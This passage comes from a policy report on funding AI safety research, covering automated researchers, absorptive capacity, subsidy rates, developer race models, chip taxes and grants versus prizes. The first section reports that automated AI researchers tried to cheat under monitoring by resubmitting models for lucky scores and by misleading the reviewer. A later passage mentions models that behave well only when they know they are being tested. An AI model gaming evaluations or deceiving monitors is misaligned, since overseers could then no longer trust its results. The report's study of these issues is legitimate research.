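For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A monitor checked the code for cheating, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability. The automated researchers could read one another's results and build on them.

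The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The automated result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so its score may partly reflect luck.

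An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one person would earn in eight hours. These figures leave out the cost of the chips used for training and of the staff who built and checked the benchmarks.

The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance, and some involved trying to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts made it into the reported results, but a system that tried harder to hide its cheating could be more difficult to catch. The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure, so it doesn't show that AI can find unknown dangers or do research whose quality is hard to judge.

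#### Saving money until these systems improve

A ministry might hold back most of its money until automated researchers can do more, since they may also become cheaper. Epoch estimates that the price of a new ability falls by about 66% a quarter when it first appears, slowing to 32% after two years, as Hindustan Times reports. A ministry that waits six months after a breakthrough could save most of the cost.

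The gain depends on how much of a project AI can do. If it can do a share a of the work at 1/k of the cost, the same money pays for

1 / (1 − a + a/k)

times as many projects. At $4 an hour instead of $150, k is about 37. If a is 40%, the money pays for 1.64 times as many projects, and even free automation would raise this only to 1.67. If a is 90%, it pays for about eight times as many. People still have to choose the problem, build the tests and check the results, and the more of this they have to do, the less the ministry gains by waiting.

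The useful period may also be short, perhaps only as long as Gan's 18-month takeoff. If a ministry took six months to award the money and companies took another six to adopt the results, only six months would be left for research. Companies may keep their best systems for themselves at that stage, and demand for compute could be very high. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in tasks that last for days and so takes much longer to test.

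Today's systems are cheap enough for a ministry to use without a large reserve. Early money should go to new benchmarks, tests hidden from automated researchers, and people who can check those researchers' work. Later systems will need all three too.

### $100 million now or in two years

Suppose a ministry can spend $100 million on compute in either January 2027 or January 2029. Suppose also that results take two years, and that knowledge grows with the square root of compute, or of the number of tasks or experiments. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, results from the 2027 spending have a 72% chance of arriving before advanced AI, and results from the 2029 spending have about a 50% chance. Under Ord's forecast, the chances are about 90% and 80%.

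| What the money buys | Amount in 2029 relative to 2027 | Value of waiting relative to spending now, Kokotajlo | Value of waiting relative to spending now, Ord | Best share to spend now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, improving 49% a year | 2.2 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 36–48% |
| Chips, improving 6% a year | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 53–65% |
| Tokens, 40% cheaper each year | 2.8 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 31–43% |
| Fixed tasks, 5-fold cheaper each year | 25 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5–8% |
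| Frontier experiments, 3-fold dearer each year | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 92–95% |

A value above 1 favours waiting if the ministry must spend the whole sum at once. In the last column, the lower figure uses Ord's forecast and the higher one Kokotajlo's. For chips, the decision is close under Kokotajlo's forecast, and a slowdown in chip progress would reverse the result under Ord's. If the legislature were only 60% likely to provide the later money, the value of waiting to buy chips would fall to about 0.6 or 0.8, even at the faster rate. The table also leaves out any protection that early results provide before 2031.

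In the frontier figures, an experiment in 2029 is no more valuable than one in 2027. But a later experiment would study a more capable model. If each 2029 experiment therefore contributed three times as much knowledge, the value of waiting would rise to about 0.7 or 0.9. The ministry will also need to test the 2029 models when they appear, however much it spent in 2027.

A real budget would probably buy several of these things. Suppose the ministry sets aside $50 million for frontier experiments, $40 million for chips and $10 million for fixed tasks. With chips improving by 49% a year, it should spend about $68 million of this $100 million in 2027 under Kokotajlo's forecast, or $61 million under Ord's. Most of the 2027 spending would go to frontier experiments, and less than $1 million to fixed tasks.

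## Growing the budget at a pace researchers can absorb

A ministry can buy $100 million of chips with a single contract, but it can't hire experienced safety researchers that way. Every research field has an absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can turn into research. Funding beyond that amount goes to higher pay and weaker projects, so research grows more slowly than the budget.

### How extra money turns into higher pay

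Most research money pays salaries. If a government doubles its spending and few new people can do the work, employers bid against one another for the same staff. The outcome depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If the whole budget goes on pay and grows by a factor of m, the number of researchers grows by a factor of

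m^(e / (1 + e))

Suppose the budget doubles. If e is 0.2, the field gains only 12% more researchers, and pay rises by 78%. If e is 3, it gains 68% more researchers, and pay rises by 19%.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may therefore be 30–50% too high. Companies that receive no public money also have to pay scientists more, so they do less research.

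Later studies support part of this. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, found that when a Dutch tax scheme covered a 10% larger share of research wages, those wages rose by about 2%. But Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, found that the extra private research that follows defence research spending raises productivity. Higher pay for the same work wouldn't have that effect.

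Public money can also train new researchers, though slowly. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of funding from unexpected differences between what the US Department of Energy requested for each energy technology and what Congress gave it. In these early results, a 10% rise in accumulated funding brings 2–4% more doctoral dissertations on that technology. Doubling the funding would therefore bring only about 15–32% more. Each extra dissertation costs $3 million to $6 million, although that money also pays for other research.

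Drawing established scientists into a new topic is also expensive. The economist Kyle Myers studied special calls for proposals from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In an early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimates that even a small change of direction takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year per scientist. Myers (2020) also shows that scientists are much more likely to answer a call that resembles their earlier work. A safety ministry should therefore get more for its money by recruiting researchers from nearby fields, such as cybersecurity or machine learning reliability, than from distant ones.

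### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-known example of a rapid increase is the doubling of the NIH budget. In 1998 a coalition in Congress wanted to double it over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that annual spending rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a real increase of 66% by the price index for medical research. Growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007. After adjusting for inflation in research costs, the budget had fallen 10.9% by 2007.

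The table shows what happened to applications for the NIH's main research grants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time applicants: awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| First-time applicants: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Previously funded: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Previously funded: awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
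| Previously funded: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

By 2006 the NIH was making fewer of these awards to each group than in 1998, although its budget had about doubled before adjusting for inflation. Larger grants explain part of the drop. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of awards for new projects rose by 30%, while their average size rose by 59%. Some of the increase in size covered inflation or paid for more staff.

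Researchers reacted to the worse odds by applying more often. In 1997, 55% of successful new projects had won funding on their first submission, but by 2007 only 28% had. Each resubmission could delay a project by about a year and took up reviewers' time.

Much of the harm fell on young researchers. Senior scientists had used the new money to hire postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate, but the number of scientists who led their own projects barely changed. When growth stopped, the new postdocs competed for too few permanent jobs. Young scientists had already been losing ground before the doubling. The share of grants that went to scientists aged 35 or under fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005, and the extra money did not reverse the decline.

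It is unclear how much science the doubling produced. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a count in which US biomedical publications kept growing after 1999, but no faster than before. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the money, or whether their quality changed.

#### Why they recommend steadier growth

Freeman and Van Reenen use a simple equation for the number of researchers, K:

K this year = new researchers + (1 − δ) × K last year

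Here δ is the share of researchers who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and the government wants 2,000. If it adds 200 a year for five years, the field has to recruit 290 people in the fifth year, counting replacements. In the sixth year it needs only 100, so about two thirds of the openings disappear even though nobody has cut the budget. If the government spreads the growth over ten years, recruitment peaks at 195 and then falls by about half.

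Disruption also tends to grow faster than the number of people a field adds each year. If it rises with the square of that number, adding 1,000 people over five years causes twice as much total disruption as adding them over ten. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore advise governments to choose a lasting level of research and approach it smoothly. They suggest that each grant include money for a stabilisation fund, which universities would use to support researchers when growth slows. They also favour younger applicants over equally good older ones, partly because the young have more years to use what they learn. That reason is weaker for AI safety if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years.

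Doubling a budget in five years takes growth of only about 15% a year, which is slower than AI safety has grown recently. For a ministry funding AI safety, a sudden stop in budget growth is a greater concern than growth at that pace.

### How many people can do the work

By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, and about 600 of them did technical research. By the same count, about 300 people did technical research in 2022, which implies growth of 26% a year. A later correction raised the figures for earlier years, so the true rate may be lower.

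Grant competitions give a second measure. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of the Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of the applications. Its smaller programme on risks to infrastructure and public services drew over 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

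These low success rates don't show that the field could use ten times as much money. Many of the 700 or so proposals that missed the Alignment Project's shortlist may have been weak or come from people with no experience of alignment. The 41 proposals that were shortlisted but not funded are better evidence of how much more the field could use. The AI Security Institute awarded between £50,000 and £1 million per project, with an average of about £450,000. At that average, funding all 41 would have cost about £18 million. The NIH considers it desirable to fund roughly a quarter of the applications it receives, given their quality. By that standard, the Alignment Project could have funded 200 projects for £90 million, but a new field may have a smaller share of good proposals.

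A funder could settle much of the question of how fast its budget can grow by publishing its reviewers' scores. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the US National Science Foundation funded 76% of its highly rated proposals in 1997 and 62% in 2006. In 2006 it turned down highly rated proposals totaling $2 billion, which is a direct estimate of how much more it could have spent without accepting weaker work.

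Money also takes time to reach researchers. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the first funding round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later, with only a week to assess the initial applications. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the awards on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the round opened. Researchers who had to hire staff would have started even later.

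#### Supervisors and pay

New researchers need someone to teach them. Suppose 200 people in a field of 1,000 can supervise, and each can take on three newcomers every two years. The field can add at most 300 people a year, or 30%, no matter how many apply. A doctorate takes about four years, but an experienced machine-learning engineer may need only months of guidance, so the limit depends heavily on who the newcomers are.

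Public bodies also compete with AI companies for staff. IFP assumes a technical salary of $195,200 in its costing of the American testing centre. If companies offered the same people twice as much, matching those offers for 100 staff would cost another $19.5 million a year, almost double the centre's appropriation for 2026.

A public body may not have to match competing salaries in full, since some people will accept less to do work they think important. But Lehr estimates that a firm which cut its inventors' pay by 10% would lose about 26% of them. If the same holds in reverse, an institute that wants 26% more researchers must pay everyone 10% more, which raises its wage bill by 39%. Lehr's estimate describes one employer hiring from others. A whole field has fewer places to recruit from, so it would probably have to raise pay further.

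A public institute adds much more to total safety research by hiring people from capability research than by hiring them from companies' safety teams. Hiring someone from a company's safety team adds little unless the company hires a replacement or the institute gives that person more freedom to publish.

### A tenfold rise in a field of 1,000

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each costing $350,000 a year including overheads, and can grow by 30% a year. A government raises the yearly budget from $350 million to $3.5 billion at once and keeps it there. The table shows how much of the extra $3.15 billion a year could pay for additional researchers at the old cost. It also shows a more optimistic case in which higher pay and better training raise growth to 50%.

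| Year | Researchers at 30% growth | Share of the increase that becomes research | Researchers at 50% growth | Share of the increase that becomes research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 3% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2 | 1,690 | 8% | 2,250 | 14% |
| 3 | 2,197 | 13% | 3,375 | 26% |
| 4 | 2,856 | 21% | 5,063 | 45% |
| 5 | 3,713 | 30% | 7,594 | 73% |
| All five years | | 15% | | 33% |

If the field grows by 30% a year, it won't reach 10,000 researchers until the ninth year. A budget that grew at the same rate would fund the same researchers over the first five years for $4.1 billion instead of $17.5 billion.

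Even these shares are optimistic, because they are calculated as if all researchers were equally productive. If nobody leaves, 41% of the researchers in year five will have joined in the previous two years. At 50% growth, 56% will have, and the experienced minority would spend much of their time teaching the newcomers.

### Spending that needs fewer safety researchers

Governments can spend some of the money despite the shortage of researchers. Compute makes existing researchers more productive. Engineers from other fields can build testing software, run experiments and secure model files after a short introduction. AI companies and other industries employ so many engineers that a safety budget would hardly affect engineers' pay. Training places use money now and increase how much funding the field can absorb later. Automated researchers could also increase it, though people still have to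 check their work.

In the first year of the example, a ministry could spend $105 million on the 300 new researchers. Suppose it also gave each of the 1,300 researchers $200,000 of extra compute ($260 million), hired 1,000 engineers at $350,000 each ($350 million), and paid for 500 places on taught courses at $60,000 each ($30 million). This would bring the total to $745 million, raising the share of the increase spent from 3% to 24%. The ministry couldn't spend the rest equally well by buying more of the same, because the researchers can direct only so many engineers and plan only so many experiments.

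### When waste is worth accepting

Governments sometimes accept high costs to get results sooner. Freeman and Van Reenen concede in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology) that sharp funding increases are sometimes better than steady growth. If dangerous AI may arrive in three years, a ministry that expands slowly to avoid every wasteful grant could finish too late.

Suppose the tenfold budget in the example raises growth from 30% to 50% a year. Over five years, it would cost $13.4 billion more than the steadier budget and produce about 8,000 more researcher-years of work. Each extra researcher-year would cost about $1.7 million, almost five times the normal price.

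If the ministry could instead save the money for four years, short timelines alone justify paying up to about twice the normal price under Kokotajlo's forecast, or 1.3 times under Ord's. Paying five times the normal price makes sense only if safety research is worth far more than it normally costs. Of the two estimates based on Jones's work, one shows a large gain even at five times the normal price, and the other shows a loss at the normal price.

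Rapid growth also does more damage if the forecast proves wrong and the legislature loses interest. A ministry can limit the damage by offering fixed-term contracts, telling recruits when the funding will end, and paying into a stabilisation fund. If it sets aside 5% of a constant grants budget each year for five years, it can cover a quarter of one year's grants when the increase ends.

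## Setting the subsidy's rate, recipients and conditions

A ministry that has found good projects still has to decide how much of each to pay for. The basic rule is that the subsidy for a unit of research should equal the benefit that reaches other people:

subsidy = (1 − k) × b

Here b is the total benefit of one more unit, and k is the share that the company keeps. Suppose a test for hidden behaviour in AI models costs a company £1 million to develop and brings £1 million of benefits, of which the company keeps 30%. The company needs a subsidy of £700,000 to break even. The learning subsidy for early audits follows the same rule, with b as the saving to later testers.

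The rate should therefore differ between recipients. A university that publishes everything keeps almost none of the benefit, so the ministry should pay nearly the full cost. A company that protects its own servers might keep 80% of the benefit, which would justify a subsidy of 20% of the cost. Nobody has measured these shares, so the ministry has to judge them case by case.

### Displaced money and the cost of taxes

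The formula applies to the last project worth doing. In the next table, a company can choose among five projects that each cost £1 million, and it keeps 30% of the benefit of each.

| Project | Total benefit | Company's share | Subsidy it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5m | £1.5m | None |
| 2 | £4m | £1.2m | None |
| 3 | £3m | £0.9m | £0.1m |
| 4 | £2m | £0.6m | £0.4m |
| 5 | £1m | £0.3m | £0.7m |

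If the ministry offers £700,000 for every project, the company runs all five and receives £3.5 million. Of this, £1.4 million goes to projects 1 and 2, which the company would have run anyway.

The taxes that raise this money also discourage some useful work and investment. Suppose this costs society an extra 20p for each pound of tax. A subsidy of £700,000 then brings a net gain of £2.3 million, while £400,000 brings about £2.7 million. The higher rate adds only project 5, whose benefit equals its cost, and pays the company more for the other four. The ministry should therefore offer less than the formula gives when it can't avoid paying for research that would happen anyway.

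For a single grant, the test is whether the benefit of each extra pound of research exceeds

1 + (c + d × h) / (1 − d)

c is the extra cost of each pound of tax, and d is again the share of public money that replaces companies' own spending. h is the net harm to society from each pound that companies then spend elsewhere. With c at 20p, d at 60% and h at zero, the research has to return more than £1.50 per pound. If the company moves the displaced money into a capability race, and each pound does 50p of net harm, the threshold rises to £2.25.

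Some proposals are designed to pay only for extra research. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans in Congress for a 25% tax credit on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on AI security research than in the previous year and publish its findings. In the example above, a 25% credit would add only project 3.

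If a 25% credit covered all of a company's spending once it passed last year's total, a company that went from $100 million to $101 million would receive about $25 million for $1 million of extra research. If the credit covered only the increase over the previous year, a company that permanently raised its spending by $10 million a year would receive $2.5 million once, or 5% of the extra cost over five years. A fixed baseline, such as average annual spending in the three years before the scheme, avoids both problems, although it gradually becomes a poorer guide to what the company would have spent without the credit.

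### When developers compete

The formula treats each company separately, but a subsidy to one AI developer also changes what its rivals do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. For each developer,

performance = M × P^β

safety = A × S^α × performance^(−θ)

P and S are the compute the developer uses for performance and safety, and M and A measure how productive it is at each. β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to more compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance.

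A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize, but a disaster cancels the prize and harms every developer. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and in an alternative version, only the winner can.

#### When dearer compute helps

If the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 1. If θ is 1.5 and a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 16%, from 9 to 7.6. A higher price then makes disaster less likely because the safety gained from lower performance outweighs the safety lost from doing less safety work. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19%, so a higher price makes disaster more likely.

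A general compute subsidy can therefore help or do harm depending on θ, which nobody has measured for catastrophic failures. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that larger language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates. This gives some support for a low θ, but the chance of a rude or harmful answer may change quite differently from the chance of losing control of a model.

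Governments should also consider the number of competitors, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources make AGI safer only when few companies compete. Dziuda, a coauthor, suggests in the UChicago Harris article that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A ministry that knows neither θ nor the number of companies above which extra resources stop making AGI safer has no good safety argument for a general subsidy.

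#### When one large subsidy helps

A sufficiently large subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Rivals become practically unable to compete, so the subsidized developer can stop worrying about speed and spend its cheap compute on safety. But unless θ is quite low, a smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, because it strengthens one competitor without ending the race.

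Subsidising AI companies' compute would cost far more than a safety budget could cover. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Halving the price of that compute would cost $25 billion a year, about 300 times the full proposed budget for the American testing centre. Even a half-price subsidy is too small to end the race in the examples Jensen and colleagues use to compare recipients.

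The result also depends on the prize being fixed, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly hold if a developer would hurry even without rivals. A national government may be unable to push foreign rivals out of the race.

#### The productive developer or the cautious one

If θ is high, a ministry with a moderate sum to spend can reasonably subsidise the developer that is best at improving performance, because a larger lead lets that developer spend more on safety. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, the subsidy does more good for the less productive developer, which would otherwise skimp on safety to keep up. But when θ is very high, the safest choice in Jensen and colleagues' example is to subsidise neither.

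If "cautious" means believing that safety is hard to achieve, the case for subsidizing the more cautious developer depends on how much its rival disagrees. The subsidy should go to the more cautious developer when its rival thinks safety is almost trivial, but only if no developer except the winner can cause a disaster. If the two disagree only moderately, the same subsidy can do more for safety when it goes to the less cautious one.

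"Cautious" can also mean that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster. In many cases it is again better to subsidise the less cautious developer, because if it falls behind, it gives up more safety to catch up than a cautious one would.

| Choice | When it raises safety | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer compute for everyone | θ is above α/β | Identical developers |
| Very large subsidy to one developer | It effectively removes the competition | Fixed prize; disaster is costly to developers |
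| Subsidy to the more productive developer instead of its rival | θ is high, if any developer can cause a disaster; θ is above −1, if only the winner can | Developers otherwise identical |
| Subsidy to the developer that thinks safety is harder | Its rival is far more optimistic | Only the winner can cause a disaster |

All four results assume that developers choose their spending once, at the same time, and know each other's situation and beliefs. They also assume that no developer enters or leaves the race. Jensen and colleagues tested the results on many combinations of inputs but didn't prove them mathematically, and most of the cases have only two developers.

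They also assume that every developer values performance and cares about safety only because it protects the rewards. A university or public institute that cares only about safety has no reason to cut corners in response to a rival. A ministry that wants to avoid intensifying the race can give such institutions most of the money and judge subsidies to AI companies much more strictly.

### Conditions on public help

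*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises the same team's follow-up work, which compares a general compute subsidy with more restricted measures. Payments or penalties that depend on an audit were the most effective.

| Condition | How it works | Main weakness | Result of the modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Government lowers the price of all compute | Developer can spend the gain on speed | Least effective |
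| Safety work only | Government lowers the price of inputs for safety research | Developer can relabel capability research | Roughly speaking, better than a general subsidy |
| Safety certificate | Developer receives a subsidy on all its spending if its plans meet a safety threshold | Auditor has to judge the level of safety | Can be much better than a safety-only subsidy, in cost and in effect |
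| Penalty without a certificate | Developer pays if it misses the threshold | Government needs legal authority | Can also be much better than a safety-only subsidy |

#### Relabelled capability work

A subsidy for safety work gives companies a reason to label more of their research as safety. Suppose a company spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on capability, and the government pays half the cost of safety work. If the company reports its spending honestly, it receives $50 million. If it relabels $200 million of capability research as safety, the subsidy rises to $150 million. Two thirds of that pays for capability research, which reduces the company's cost for that research by 11%.

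A company can do this without lying, since methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback serve both safety and capability research. An auditor can't easily tell the two apart by inspecting the computers. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder.

A ministry can reduce relabelling by listing the kinds of work it will support and paying a lower rate for work with two purposes. The publication condition in the tax credit proposal also helps, because a company will hesitate to publish a valuable capability result in return for a 25% credit. But the company can still relabel work it planned to publish anyway, and the capability results it publishes may speed up its rivals' work.

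#### Paying for certified safety

A certificate makes it less useful for developers to relabel other research as safety research, because payment depends on the level of safety rather than on what the research is called. The developer that looks safest today might use the money to race, so the auditor examines each developer's spending plans and assesses how safe it will be after it receives the subsidy.

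Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on compute, and earning the certificate would cost it $300 million in safety work and lost time. A 5% subsidy on all its compute would be worth $250 million, so the developer would turn it down and the government would pay nothing. A 7% subsidy would be worth $350 million, so the developer would accept. A lower rate could be enough if rivals also accept, because the developer would then have less reason to fear falling behind. The government should therefore offer the same terms to every serious competitor.

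Penalties use less public money than rewards, and developers may even welcome them. A developer might prefer a safer race but refuse to slow down alone. With a heavy penalty in place, it can expect its rivals to slow down too. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that in several scenarios, rewards for safe developers can speed up development while keeping their choices safe. The added speed is an advantage if faster AI is valuable, but a drawback if speed is itself dangerous.

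Both payments and penalties depend on reliable certification, which may not be possible for the most serious failures. If models behave well only when they recognise that they are being tested, a generous subsidy rewards companies for passing the test rather than for making their models safe. The government should begin with requirements that auditors can check directly, such as the security of model files or access for outside evaluators, and hold back part of the payment until the model has been in use for some time.

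Governments could attach the same conditions to help that isn't labelled as a safety subsidy. IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts with federal help. It notes that developers risk falling behind if they pay for enough security to keep out state-backed hackers. Faster construction also helps developers build stronger models, so the government should require proof of good security before helping them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a scheme of safety and security oversight. That would need little public money, but it would work only while chips are scarce and governments control who gets them.

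### A tax on chips

Jones asks whether a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips used for AI, should pay for safety research. In a later article by Stanford GSB (2026), he lists such a tax among his ideas for slowing the race. The heaviest users of computing power would pay for the research, and the tax's revenue would grow with the industry. The tax could also reduce danger directly if θ is above α/β.

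A levy large enough to fund research could be far too small to slow anyone down. A 1% charge on OpenAI's $50 billion would raise $500 million a year, about six times the full proposed budget for the American testing centre. If chips keep improving as fast as they did from 2023 to 2025, nine days of progress would offset that charge, and about three months would offset a 10% charge.

Epoch AI points out that the leading AI developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, so the tax would also fall on many buyers outside the race. A university with a fixed budget could buy about 9% fewer chips under a 10% tax. The government could exempt groups below a certain total amount of compute and refund the tax on chips used for public research. It should count a company's subsidiaries together, so that the company can't avoid the tax by dividing its purchases among them.

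A company could also move its data centres or rent chips abroad. A tax on customers' use of AI is harder to avoid this way, and *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes one, a surcharge at the point of sale. But it would not cover the computing that companies use to develop new models.

The most serious objection is that the research budget would depend on the activity the tax discourages. If companies bought 40% less computing power, a $500 million research budget would shrink to $300 million, even though models already in use might still be dangerous. The ministry would also have a financial interest in the industry's growth. The legislature can avoid both problems by paying the revenue into the general treasury and setting the safety budget separately.

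#### Levies proposed in Congress

In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several AI taxes, mainly to help workers and households. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment and put the money into a trust fund for job creation (Thomson Reuters, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). The programmes would include jobs in scientific research, a far broader category than AI safety. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use (Fulton, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*).

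A white paper by Senator Ron Wyden proposes removing some tax breaks for new data centres and adding a tax on gross receipts, according to the Tax Foundation. Wyden would use some of the new revenue for displaced workers, while Senator Elizabeth Warren would invest the revenue from her own proposal in workers generally (Fortune, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the largest levy, a one-time 50% tax on AI companies that would give the public shares in them. He hopes to raise a $7 trillion fund and pay 5% of its value directly to the public each year, which could come to $1,000 a person. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the tax would probably lower the company values on which that estimate depends. A small yearly levy for research would affect company values much less, but its backers would still need to write that purpose into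 the law.

#### Paying from general taxes

General taxation spreads the cost widely and gives researchers a steadier budget. A $1.1 billion programme, equal to a third of federal non-defence AI research spending, would cost about $3.20 per American each year. If raising the tax costs society an extra 20%, that adds $220 million. Tax revenue can also fund work that no levy-paying company wants, such as a test that exposes a common fault in its products.

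If general taxation funds the subsidy, taxpayers pay for danger that companies create. A chip tax is fairer in this respect, and more efficient if computing power does harm that its users don't pay for. Otherwise, a tax on one industry usually does more economic damage than a broad tax that raises the same amount. A programme of about $1 billion doesn't need its own tax, and a ministry shouldn't delay it while the legislature debates one.

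### Making companies set aside compute

A government could instead require each AI company to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project proposes such a minimum for transparent safety research, and another for customers. The safety requirement would cost the government little beyond inspection, and companies would do the research on models that outsiders may never see.

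*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tests the idea with three competing companies.

| Compulsory safety share | Capability research's share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

The rule reduces the danger, but it also makes companies race faster, because more safety knowledge makes speed less risky. By the model's formulas, a 25% safety share would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 46% if capability research stayed at 50%. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the gain. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers the chance to 4.1%.

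At a 25% safety share, the companies in the model leave no compute for customers, because the model doesn't count revenue from services. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less. The starting risk of 75% is again the AI Futures Project's judgment.

A compulsory share should apply to the compute a company uses each year, because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the company grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligent AI, over four years. If its capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, as Epoch AI reports, 20% of the 2023 total was only about 2% of the 2025 total.

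Relabelling is as much of a problem here as with a safety-only subsidy, since a company can meet its quota by renaming capability research as safety research. Existing audits don't solve this. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, includes outside audits of safety controls but doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

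The government could reduce relabelling by requiring companies to give part of the share to outside researchers, who would choose their own projects. One percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would give them $500 million worth of compute, paid for by the company. The government would still have to pay their salaries, and a public body should choose who receives the compute, so that a company can't reward researchers who avoid embarrassing questions.

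## Choosing between grants, prizes, purchase commitments and other instruments

A ministry can pay for the same research through a grant, a prize or a purchase contract, and the choice determines who loses money if the research fails. Push funding pays for research in advance, while pull funding pays for results once they exist.

Suppose a project to build a safety tool costs £2 million, takes three years and has a 10% chance of success. With a grant, the ministry pays £2 million and gets nothing nine times out of ten. With a prize, the team has to raise the £2 million itself. If its investors want a return of 20% a year, the team needs an expected payment of about £3.5 million, so the prize has to be nearly £35 million. Each serious attempt then costs the ministry 73% more on average than a grant would.

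The prize can still be cheaper, because the ministry may not know which applicants have any chance. A team that knows its idea won't work may still accept a grant, but it has no reason to spend its own money competing for a prize. If half of the grants go to such teams, each serious attempt costs £4 million in grants. In this example, pull funding is cheaper if more than 42% of the grants would go to such teams. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) make a similar argument about vaccines in *Advance Market Commitments*, though they want pull funding to supplement push funding, not replace it.

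### Research grants

Grants require the funder to specify the least in advance. The funder names a topic, reviewers rank the proposals, and the chosen researchers receive money before they produce results. The government bears nearly all the risk, because researchers who find nothing normally keep the money.

Some of the best evidence comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, under which 11 federal agencies must spend 3.2% of their outside research budgets on small firms. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 firms that applied for energy grants between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. Howell compared firms just above and just below the cutoff, which should have been similar apart from the grant.

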